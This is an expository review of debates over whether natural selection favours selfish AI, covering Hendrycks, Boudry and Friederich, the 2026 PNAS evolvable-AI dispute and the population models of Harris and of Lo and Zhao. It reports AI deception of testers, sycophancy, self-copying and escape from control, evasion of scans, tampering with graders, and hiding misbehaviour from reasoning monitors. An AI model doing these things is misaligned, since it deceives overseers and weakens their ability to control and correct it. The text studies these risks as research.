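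Such a world might be full of variety, because competitiveness depends on the environment. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. If each strategy is vulnerable to some other, a locust world might keep changing, as an ecosystem does, and be more interesting than a galaxy filled with paperclips. It might also contain consciousness, if every intelligent mind that models itself is conscious. Carlsmith is less hopeful that it would be beautiful or kind. He does not find missiles especially beautiful, though some people say that whatever works well is beautiful. Competitors might cooperate with useful allies, but they would have no reason to be kind to the weak. He suggests that people might feel about the result much as they feel about nature, which some admire and others find appalling.

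A few writers welcome this kind of future. Nick Land believes that capitalism already tends towards pursuing power and intelligence as ends in themselves, and he celebrates the growth of intelligence. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, thought that evolution was leading to an "Omega Point" in which complexity, consciousness and love would become one. Carlsmith says that Teilhard even dismissed the danger of an asteroid, because it would cut evolution short before God's purpose was complete. That confidence comes from faith in the Omega Point rather than from the history of evolution. Land needs no such faith, but his view appeals only to people who value intelligence whatever it is used for. Carlsmith is curious about that idea but will not value power for its own sake.

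Another listener thought that competition might reward goodness, as markets do when firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that a market of a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could be very efficient without producing anything that matters. He also thinks that when strong competition selects for only one of two different things, the two usually diverge in the end, even if they went together before.

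Carlsmith concludes that unrestrained competition might turn out acceptable but is likely enough to be terrible that nobody should simply allow it. He thinks the best futures would need substantial limits on competition, at least against locust values, even though whoever enforced the limits might abuse them. An audience member said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, and Carlsmith agreed that he was not departing far from that.

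Carlsmith expects locusts to develop gradually, which would make a ban on them harder to enforce than if they appeared fully formed. An agent may first seek money or territory for some other purpose and later come to want it for its own sake. If this change makes the agent more competitive, selection will favour each step, long before anyone would call the agent a locust.

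## Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that gradual selection of the kind Carlsmith expects to produce locusts is already shaping commercial AI systems. He directs the Center for AI Safety, and his argument requires neither emulations nor starships, only rivalry between companies and between armies. It runs as follows:

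1. AI systems vary, later ones inherit traits from earlier ones, and some spread faster than others because of their traits. Natural selection therefore acts on them.
2. Competition among companies and among armies weakens human control over which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the exceptions in nature would not protect humans.
4. So the most influential AI systems will probably deceive people, gather power and displace them.

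Few people dispute that AI systems vary and have descendants of a sort. Companies adapt general models to different tasks, and a new version usually reuses code, data or design from an old one. Hendrycks requires only that successive versions resemble each other, so a system does not have to reproduce itself. He gives the example of Google's Chrome, a web browser whose design spread without any browser copying itself. Chrome won users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's replacement for Explorer runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

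Hendrycks illustrates how competition might weaken control of AI with a story about companies that use AI agents. At first a company checks everything its agent does. After a year without mistakes it stops checking, because the checks take time and its rivals have dropped theirs. It then gives the agent access to bank accounts and the power to hire staff. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options and tends to earn more, so other companies copy it. In war the pressure could be greater. Commanders who are certain they will lose unless they give their weapons more autonomy might accept a 10% chance of losing control of them.

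Hendrycks sees early signs of this in the history of AI. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov by following rules that its engineers could read. Later systems taught themselves, and their makers understand them much less well. This shift is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is not evidence that the systems became more selfish or that people lost control over which ones to copy.

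Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection and writes that "this leaves only a question of evolutionary pressure's intensity". He expects the pressure to be high if there are many different systems, they adapt quickly and competition is fierce. But strong pressure could favour obedience as easily as selfishness.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls an organism or an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, does this without a plan when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. Similarly, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless counts as selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is. So does an AI that helps engineers build a better successor that is harder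 to understand, or one that is kind to other AIs but not to people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

Because this definition is so broad, the third premise is easier to accept but gives less support to the conclusion. Mechanical looms would be selfish in much the same sense, since they spread through the textile industry and put weavers out of work, but they could not deceive their owners. Hendrycks therefore needs separate reasons to expect deception and power-seeking. He suggests that a system that is hard to switch off will stay in use longer, and that one with more resources can do more for its owner and so attract more customers. A system that can lie also has an option that an honest rival lacks. These advantages are plausible, but each depends on what owners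 notice and tolerate.

### Why kinship and trade would not protect people

Natural selection also produces altruism, especially among relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. For two identical copies of an AI r would be 1, and almost any useful help would qualify. Between an AI and a human it would be about zero, so no benefit to the human could be large enough. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his point does not depend on it.) He concludes that kin selection would make AIs favour one another over us. We are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, he adds, and we would not want AIs to treat us as we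 treat cows.

Hendrycks does not expect competition between groups to make AIs cooperate with people either. Chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop but attack other troops, and an all-AI group would probably outcompete one that included people. Reciprocity would last only while people had something to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, and very capable AIs might have as little reason to cooperate with humans. Millidge's account of cooperation has the same weakness, since a much stronger party can often do better by defecting.

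Hendrycks also does not trust AIs to become more moral as they become more intelligent. Greater intelligence would protect people in this way only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. A utilitarian AI, for example, might decide that the resources that keep humans alive would produce more pleasure if used to run digital minds.

All this leaves out copying, which people can offer an AI for as long as they own the computers. A useful AI spreads because people choose to run more copies of it, however little it resembles them. Hendrycks agrees that usefulness helps an AI spread, but he expects competition to take that choice away from people. His argument therefore depends mostly on his second premise.

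### The remedies

Hendrycks recommends combining many safeguards because he expects each to have flaws. One is a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for several moral theories, in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to be true, and acts on the bargain they reach. Another is an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks an agent's harmful actions even when nobody is watching. He also suggests using AIs to inspect other AIs for signs of deception.

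These safeguards apply to individual systems, and a company that installs them may lose business to one that does not. He therefore wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation, without waiting for accidents, and to cooperate internationally to remove the pressure to compete. He also proposes a "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and humans that would restrain any AI that tried to dominate the rest. The coalition could not restrain an AI stronger than all its members combined, and it would be disastrous if its AI members turned on the humans.

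Hendrycks's most contentious advice is to give AIs no rights for the next several decades and to avoid building any that can suffer. Rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs multiply. But the two parts of the advice have to be followed together, because if a developer built AIs that could suffer, a ban on rights would leave them unprotected.

### How Darwinian AI development is

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that we can infer little from this about what kind of AI will result. Following a later book by Godfrey-Smith, they argue that a process can meet the conditions and still be only weakly Darwinian. Empires, for instance, grow at different rates but do not have offspring in any clear sense, and most computer viruses multiply without mutating.

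They compare such processes along several dimensions. They assess AI development on only some of these, so the other ratings in this table are rough judgements:

| Dimension | Strongly Darwinian evolution | AI development now | How Darwinian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with a few errors that supply variation | Copies of a finished model are exact, so variation must come from elsewhere | Partly |
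| Source and size of changes | Random and mostly small | Mostly deliberate, and sometimes a whole new design | Weakly |
| Effect of a small change on success | Usually small | Small for some adjustments, large for others | Partly |
| Separate reproductive parts | Eggs and sperm pass on traits, the rest of the body does not | Later versions may reuse a model's trained network, but usually not what it picked up in a conversation | Partly |
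| Cause of success | The organism's own traits | The system's abilities, but also price, marketing and the developer's wealth | Partly |
| Lines of descent | Traits come from one or two parents | Developers borrow from many rivals | Weakly |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators | Weakly |

Not all of the low ratings are reassuring. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection is weaker when lineages exchange traits freely, but they also note that bacteria often exchange genes and still evolve very effectively. If a manipulative design made money, every company could copy it, so it could spread without its inventor driving the others out of business. Deliberate changes can also speed up adaptation, as Lo and Zhao show with their model of inherited learning. Any reassurance has to come mainly from the last row, which Boudry and Friederich also consider the most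 important.

### Tame animals and tame machines

Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Yet most breeds are meek, because people kill aggressive dogs or refuse to breed from them. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and AI systems are domesticated in the same sense as long as people decide which of them to develop, release and withdraw.

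Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" during his argument. When he shows that selection acts on AI, he uses a definition so broad that it includes selective breeding. When he argues that selection leads to selfishness, his examples are lions and liver flukes, which humans did not breed. Hendrycks had anticipated this objection in an appendix, where he argued that companies must choose whichever AI keeps them competitive. Their choices are therefore a product of competition, he argued, and it makes little difference whether we call them natural or artificial selection.

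Hendrycks is right that a breeder may have little choice, because a farmer has to raise the animals that sell. But whether those animals are aggressive depends on the buyers, and Boudry and Friederich doubt that many buyers want an AI that pursues its own survival. They don't claim that domesticated systems must be safe, since some breeders produce fighting dogs and an army could develop a lethal weapon that obeyed every order.

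In *The Selfish Machine*, a version of the argument for general readers, Boudry (2025) adds that the domestication of animals has never been complete. Pigs and sheep still struggle when people try to slaughter them, because their ancestors evolved a strong urge to survive long before anyone bred them. He thinks AI developers should aim higher and build systems with no such urge at all.

Competition can also make products safer. Boudry and Friederich cite airlines, which have become much safer while competing for passengers. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power has become safer too, under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has more uses and so more ways to fail, and because engineers do not fully understand how it works. But they point out that plant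 and animal breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics, with only occasional surprises such as poisonous potatoes.

The comparison fails when the harm is hidden. A breeder knows when a dog has bitten someone, and passengers hear about crashes, but a user may never find out that an AI has misled him. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests. Regulators therefore rewarded the cars for passing the test, believing they were clean.

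Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness from its developers must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how the selfishness arose. They add that deceit could evolve gradually only if each generation got slightly worse without provoking an effective response from the designers. This is a good answer to the worry that AIs will secretly scheme, but a system can deceive people without having motives, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software lowered emissions only during tests. If people reward an AI for answers they believe to be true, an AI that repeats their mistakes will score higher than one that corrects them, and training can reinforce this habit even in a system with no selfish aims.

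### When selfishness would follow

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that escape human control over their reproduction, which they call "going feral". If such systems copied themselves, differed from one another and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably evolve drives for survival and dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. AI systems could go feral by accident or by human design. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined a "Robotic Park", in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners use it to build more robots like themselves.

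Boudry and Friederich suggest that evolution might not be blind even outside human control, because AIs intelligent enough to redesign themselves would plan their own development. Such planning could protect a single AI with no rivals, but among many AIs, selection would still favour the fastest growers, as it would among human designers with foresight.

An AI might also seek power without any history of selection, because staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument aside. Boudry reports that both of them changed their views slightly as they worked together. He now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich worries less about them but still fears other kinds of AI catastrophe. Boudry returned to the subject in a letter published during the 2026 dispute over evolvable AI.

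### Cowen's demand for a model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks's argument was entirely verbal. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he said that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked why anyone so worried had not built a formal model of the kind common in biology and economics. He wanted any such model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, and that they can give AIs contracts that reward good results.

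Economists use such contracts to analyse employers who cannot watch their workers all the time and so pay them by results. Cowen argued that AIs might still shirk somewhat, but that people would stop investing in them if they did no work at all. Such a contract works only if the AI wants something the employer can give or withhold, and if the employer can measure the AI's work. Cowen's other suggestion, that people can copy the AIs that please them, is stronger because it requires neither condition.

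A simple model can combine it with developers' efforts to correct faults. The geneticist George Price worked out an equation, which Hendrycks mentions but does not apply, for the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors a system leaves, and Δz is the average difference in the trait between a system and its successors. A bar or an E marks an average over the population, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The first term on the right is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of anything that alters the trait as it passes from one version to the next, such as retraining.

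Suppose that half of all chatbots flatter their users (z = 1) and the other half do not (z = 0). Flatterers leave 1.1 successors each on average, and the others leave 1. With selection alone, the flatterers' share rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation and eventually approaches 100%. If developers also remove the flattery from 5% of the flatterers' successors in each generation, the share falls to 49.8% after one generation and eventually settles at 45%. To eliminate flattery, they would have to remove it from more than one in eleven of the flatterers' successors in every generation.

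In this model, either Hendrycks's prediction or Boudry and Friederich's could come true, depending on how strongly a trait helps a system spread and how often developers find and remove it. Traits that are profitable and hard to detect are the most likely to persist. The equation does not show which traits those are. Researchers have since built fuller models, which are part of the 2026 dispute.

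### Flattery as a trait that spreads

If people select AIs that please them, one likely result is flattery. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that this is a much more realistic concern than domination. Living things must keep finding food and avoiding danger to survive, so natural selection has given them drives such as hunger and fear. A large language model does nothing to secure its supply of electricity, and it gets its goals from its users. Because people select such models for usefulness, he expects them to be submissive and their typical vice to be sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. He cites reports of chatbots encouraging unhealthy beliefs until some users became psychotic or killed themselves.

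His claim about drives is more convincing for a chatbot that acts only when someone writes to it than for an agent with a long task, which might have to keep itself running to finish the job. Heylighen also makes a general argument against such dangers. He argues that no machine could calculate every consequence of its actions, since even chess allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. He concludes that an intelligent system must rely on values to judge what is relevant, and that language models absorb ordinary human values from the texts they learn from. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining only a tiny fraction of those sequences, and an AI could use similar shortcuts in pursuit of a harmful goal. Language models could also learn to scheme from human writing, which contains many examples of people who schemed successfully.

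Heylighen treats submissiveness as the opposite of selfishness, but Hendrycks had already named sycophancy in 2023 among the traits that might help an AI spread. Under Hendrycks's definition, flattery is selfish whenever it increases a system's use and leaves its users worse off, whether or not the system intends this. For example, a chatbot that praises a bad business plan may keep a customer who then loses his savings. The cases Heylighen cites are evidence that chatbots cause harm, but not that harmful chatbots spread, because a company whose chatbot harms people may also lose customers or face lawsuits. Researchers have begun to measure such effects experimentally.

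Boudry and Friederich warn against describing everything that pleases people as manipulation. Breeders copy a cocker spaniel's genes because people like floppy ears, and calling this a trick by the genes adds nothing to the explanation. Flattery differs from floppy ears because it can work against what the user wants. A spaniel buyer gets the dog he chose and will probably still be glad of it a year later. But a user who asks a chatbot for advice and gets flattery may keep choosing that chatbot because he doesn't know he hasn't received what he asked for. Domestication therefore protects people only from traits they can recognise and dislike, which may not include flattery.

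Hendrycks also describes how charm might weaken people's control over AI, though a system that merely agrees with everyone is not trying to dominate them. People who rely on an artificial companion for love or friendship may oppose switching it off, even if it has become dangerous. Dog breeders kept their animals tame by not breeding from the ones that bit, but a company that wanted to withdraw a charming, harmful chatbot would have to overrule the customers who had made it popular.

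## The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

The 2026 dispute was about AI systems that might spread without any company's permission. It began on 20 April, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels.

A major transition is a rare event that changes how evolution works, usually because units that once reproduced separately combine into a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. For example, the complex cells of animals and plants descend from a merger of two microbes. Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith popularized the idea in a 1995 book. The PNAS paper suggests that AI could bring about another major transition, in which AI would replace humans or at least dominate them.

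### Breeders and ecosystems

The paper's abstract, which The Living Library reprints, defines evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can themselves evolve. This requires the usual conditions for evolution, which are copying, inheritance, variation and unequal success. The evolving part can be much smaller than a whole AI model, such as a prompt, a learning rule, or an adapter, which is a small add-on that changes how a model behaves.

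Developers already evolve such parts on purpose. The Brighter Side of News, in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, describes several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt vary the instructions for a language model and keep those that work best. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. Researchers have also used evolution to search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

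These are examples of what the paper calls the breeder scenario, in which humans set the test and decide which variants to copy. In the ecosystem scenario, survival in an open environment determines which variants are copied. A variant that spreads quickly, takes computing time from others or avoids deletion becomes common whether or not anybody wants it to. Müller and his co-authors think catastrophe is less likely under breeding, but they don't expect breeding to remain safe.

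Farmers bred cows for milk and wheat for grain, and neither trait helps the organism escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, contrasts this with AI developers, who select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or get around their controls. Greater ability need not make a model harder to control, since it can also help the model understand what its owner wants. But the risk is one that cattle breeders never had to consider, and it weakens Boudry and Friederich's earlier comparison with domestication.

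### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

Adaptation is faster when learning can be inherited. AI systems can inherit it easily because a developer can write an improvement into the next version's files. Developers can also merge two models or attach an adapter from one model to another.

The PNAS paper suggests that a language model could work out what ability it lacked, find suitable code in a public library and add it, much as bacteria pick up genes for drug resistance from other species. If an ability requires three changes, each of which arises by chance in one copy in a million and is useless without the others, only one copy in 10¹⁸ would acquire all three at once. A system that could find a finished module would need a single step.

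Variation can also be deliberate. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine write new code, test it and build on what succeeds, though so far mostly in sandboxes, closed test environments that humans supervise. All these methods produce variants faster, but for now people still have to provide the hardware and electricity the variants need.

### Parasites in digital worlds

Biologists have been watching programs evolve in artificial ecosystems for more than thirty years. The ecologist Tom Ray designed Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Ray set no goal for them. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that shorter, faster programs spread first, and then parasites appeared that could reproduce only by using other programs' copying instructions. Hosts evolved resistance, other programs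 evolved to exploit the parasites, and groups of cooperating programs formed, which cheats then invaded.

Later experiments confirmed how readily this happens. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) began with a hand-designed replicator, and short parasites arose almost immediately. If copying time depends on length, a parasite half as long as its host can double twice while the host doubles once. After ten host doublings, the ratio of parasites to hosts would have grown about a thousandfold. In practice the parasites would run out of hosts, and both could die out. The replicators in the experiment evolved a way to slow replication, which reduced the parasites' advantage.

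Another platform, Avida, was closer to breeding because it kept the programs in separate parts of memory and rewarded them for solving logic problems. Even so, evolution could surprise Avida's designers. The physicist Chris Adami recalls in *Digital Evolution* that his team would leave an early version running overnight and find "weird things" in the morning, because the programs had evolved in a way that a bug made possible.

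This is good evidence that cheating can evolve without intelligence or intent. The PNAS paper adds two examples from nature. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals far more complex than itself, and cyanobacteria made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier organisms by releasing oxygen. But Tierra's programs could copy themselves from the start, and Ray left them free to do so. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about life in an ecosystem scenario than about the chance that AI will enter one.

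### The call for central control

Müller and his co-authors want humans to keep central control of AI reproduction, and the research centre's release says this control must be "absolute and complete". An AI would need a person's approval to deploy itself or run on its own server. Developers would treat adapters and merged models as genetic material, recording where each came from and reviewing it before reuse. They would also test routinely for deception, so that deceptive variants would lose their advantage. Müller and his co-authors also recommend licences, staged releases, audits and ways to override a running system.

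They insist on complete control because partial control favours whatever can evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI are running and 100 of them can usually evade a security scan. Each scan deletes 90% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the evaders. After five scans, about 10 ordinary copies and 59 evaders remain. If each scan deleted 99% of the ordinary copies instead, the evaders would outnumber them after three scans.

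The stricter scan selects more strongly for evasion, as the authors warn, but either scan leaves fewer than a hundred copies out of a million. Imperfect control can therefore still be very useful if defenders find another way to catch the survivors before they multiply. Perfect control would be much harder to achieve, since every country would have to enforce it, which comes close to requiring a singleton.

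### Boudry's answer

Maarten Boudry welcomed the paper's attention to evolution. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a May 2026 essay in Quillette, he wrote that natural selection is proven to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. He finds this more credible than the usual argument that an AI will try to survive because survival is useful for almost any goal. But he again held that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. In *Domesticated, Not Feral*, a July letter in PNAS, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but called the paper's view of how close it is "overstated".

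In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeding itself can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by their behavior, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. A product used a million times a day would fail this way about once a day.

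In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied by repeating his earlier point that breeders succeeded without understanding genetics, though he accepts that the method carries risks. The risks are greater for software, because a breeder who misjudges a dog gets one bad litter, while a developer can distribute a hidden fault to millions of users in a day.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They argue that deception gives an AI leverage over people, however it arose, and that the AI could use this leverage to gain the ability to copy itself. Boudry answers that real deception has to benefit the deceiver. A moth with misleading patterns on its wings intends nothing, but its genes leave more copies when the patterns fool a predator. He says that a language model gains no such benefit once it is in use, because its spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He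 thinks it only imitates the deceptive humans in its training data, although he grants that this imitation could be worrying enough.

This reply leaves out the model's successors. A model that gives testers and customers a falsely good impression can spread the way a flattering one does, and like the moth, it doesn't need to want to survive.

The authors also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm that can come from doing without a technology. He cites the opposition to nuclear power, which he blames for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He accepts that a stricter rule may be justified when a risk is catastrophic and irreversible, and he supports the authors' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. In practice,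 the two sides disagree mainly about the broader controls.

Boudry draws some comfort from biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, viruses often become less deadly, and arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side. But this comfort depends on the parasite needing its host. Cyanobacteria did not need the organisms they poisoned, and an AI that could maintain its own hardware might not need people.

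Replying to a reader, Boudry also pointed out that computer viruses and worms have been spreading since the 1980s without taking over the internet. Yet he and Friederich had earlier used computer viruses as an example of things that multiply mostly without mutating. Since people write most of the improvements to worms, their history is weak evidence about software that could improve itself. Another reader noted that feral dogs still wag their tails because they inherit traits that people bred into their ancestors. Newly feral AIs might also start out tame, but they could lose that tameness much sooner than dogs if their generations lasted hours instead of years.

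### Who does the copying

These arguments rest on a factual disagreement about who decides which AI systems are copied, and how long that will remain so. Boudry says that humans decide, and that AI systems have been fully domesticated for as long as they have existed. The PNAS paper argues that control is already spread among many people, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose trained network is public), alter it and pass it on.

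Open-weight models don't yet amount to an ecosystem scenario, which would require copies that nobody had chosen to make or keep. People still choose each version, like thousands of independent dog breeders who can't recall one another's dogs.

By July 2026, according to studies that Müller and colleagues cite, AI systems had copied themselves in tests without being explicitly told to, and had exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution. The April paper had said that no known agent could fully replicate itself and that humans still provided the maintenance.

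A population of self-copying AIs grows only if each copy leaves more than one successor on average, so a single successful copy is not enough to establish a lineage. Suppose that each copy makes five attempts to spread before defenders delete it. If 10% of attempts succeed, each copy leaves an average of 0.5 successors, and a population of 1,000 falls to about one after ten generations. If 30% succeed, the average is 1.5, and the population reaches about 58,000 over the same period. A modest gain in ability could therefore turn a shrinking population into a growing one, and better defence could reverse the change.

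A commenter on Boudry's essay thought that an incident at the AI company Hugging Face had already blurred the line between domesticated and feral AI. According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI was evaluating roughly 1,200 AI agents in 2026, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is evidence that agents can get beyond the limits their owner intended, but not that they formed a population that passed on changes and kept multiplying afterwards.

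Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed measuring how near a system is to that point. Their letter to PNAS lists five things for an assessor to check:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting or retraining itself
- what rewards or pressures favour some variants over others
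- what access it has to browsers, cloud computing, robots and the like

Developers of powerful agents would also keep records of descent, and could not release a system able to rent its own computers or deploy itself without supervision. Rana and Singh give no numerical cut-offs for the five properties, but their list would give Boudry and his opponents something to measure, where they now rely on competing intuitions about how close the danger is.

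### Harris's tree of self-designing programs

Kenneth Harris of University College London studied a breeder scenario in which AIs design their own successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, assumes that humans cannot control what a program designs but can decide how much computing power its descendants receive. Let yₙ(t) be the amount of program n in generation t. Then

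yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t),

where fₘ is the fitness that humans assign to program m, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs n as its successor. The sum runs over all programs. The equation has the same form as a standard one for biological mutation, but genes can mutate back, whereas Harris's programs never return to an earlier design. They move outwards along the branches of an infinite tree.

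A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's, but by the fourteenth, B's is larger, and its lead keeps growing. Harris calls the long-run growth factor, here 1.1 or 1.2, the lineage exponent.

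Evolution does not necessarily increase fitness in this model. If every program designs a slightly worse successor and there are no other branches, fitness can fall towards zero. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of starting a line of identical descendants. The second condition, which he calls locking, allows the population to keep a good design once one appears.

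A system with high fitness may still be bad for people. Suppose evaluators' scores are the sum of a system's real ability and the points it gains by deceiving them. An honest system with an ability of 8 scores 8, while an equally able system that gains 4 points through deception scores 12. Selection then favours deception as well as ability. This is the strongest answer to Boudry's claim that a deployed model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, although it concerns the traits of the model's successors rather than the model's own desires.

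Harris suggests basing reproduction on well-defined computational tasks instead of human judgement. In the example, both systems would then score 8. Deception would no longer bring a reward, but selection would remove it only if it also made the system worse at the task. Systems can also cheat objective scoring. In the evaluation that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

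Rare disasters are a further problem. If 99.9% of the fittest systems each do 1 unit of good and the rest each do 10,000 units of harm, the average system does about 9 units of net harm. Harris's result is that selection will find the fittest systems, but this doesn't prevent such an outcome if there is no limit to the harm a system can do.

The model leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs cannot adjust their designs in response to the behaviour of other AIs or humans. Humans also control computing power permanently in the model, so it cannot represent an escape into the ecosystem scenario.

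### When selection favours helping humans

Lo and Zhao allow for such an escape in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated November 2026. They start from Butler's guess that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them, but argue that dependence is not enough. If an AI lineage helps people and they become richer, its rivals also benefit from the richer customers without having helped.

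A helpful lineage needs a reward that its rivals don't receive. Lo and Zhao find one in shared failures. Instances of an AI that run on the same weights and infrastructure can all break down together, and they may need people to restore them. Helping works like insurance if people restore the helpful instances first.

In the model, each instance helps humans with probability f and otherwise spends everything on its own replication. Its successors inherit the value of f. In the framework that Lo and Zhao extend, selection favours the value that maximises long-run growth,

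E[ln(f·a + (1 − f)·b)],

where a and b are the numbers of successors that a helping and a self-serving instance leave, and E is an average over good and bad generations. The logarithm appears because growth compounds, so one disastrous generation can cancel the gains of many good ones.

Suppose that in nine generations out of ten a helper leaves 1.5 successors and a self-serving instance leaves 2. In the tenth, everything fails, and people restore one copy of each helper and none of the others. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure, while one that always helps grows by an average factor of 1.44 per generation. Selection favours a lineage that helps 40% of the time, which grows fastest, by an average factor of about 1.55.

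The result depends on how accurately people choose which instances to restore and how many copies each instance can restore without people's help. With these numbers, selection favours no help at all if people also restore more than about 31% of the self-serving instances. Even if people choose perfectly, helping stops being worthwhile once each instance can restore about 0.44 copies by itself.

Evolution can push a population past either threshold. AI lineages may invest in restoring themselves, or grow so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. People may also stop checking which AIs deserve restoration, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. As fewer people check, fewer AIs help, and the remaining checkers have less reason to continue.

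Lo and Zhao also model human population growth and find that selection can preserve some helpfulness in AIs, but too little to prevent human decline. If AIs cannot restore themselves, that decline eventually weakens them too, and under the model's assumptions they cannot drive humans to extinction. This supports Boudry's point about parasites, but only while AIs depend on people.

Punishment works only within limits. A weak penalty leaves self-serving behaviour advantageous, while a very strong one can make faking compliance or escaping inspection more advantageous than helping. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. In Lo and Zhao's model, even when control succeeds, helpfulness erodes after the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding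 it.

The model leaves out strategic planning by the AIs, which inherit a tendency to help. An AI that could foresee a failure might help only when it was about to need rescue. The model also measures the outcome for humans by whether their population survives and grows, so a large but miserable humanity would count as a success.

### Humans and AI as one individual

Both models treat people and AIs as separate parties. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed an alternative in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), published in PNAS seven months before the paper on evolvable AI. They argue that as people and AI grow more dependent on each other, they could begin to function as a single unit, with selection acting on the combination. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, compares this to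 the merger of microbes that produced complex cells.

A transition in which humans and AI combine would differ from one in which AI replaces people. In an earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey distinguished changes in how life stores and transmits information, such as writing, from changes that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. A combination of human and AI would be a new unit only if such combinations competed as wholes and produced others like themselves.

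A reader of Boudry's essay suggested that selection might already act on a person and an AI as a unit. Boudry replied that people have always used tools, and societies have always had to defend themselves against people who misuse tools. A tool can help its owner prosper without merging with him. The reader's case would be stronger if parents passed a personal AI on to their children and families with better AIs had more descendants, because the AI's success would then depend on the family's.

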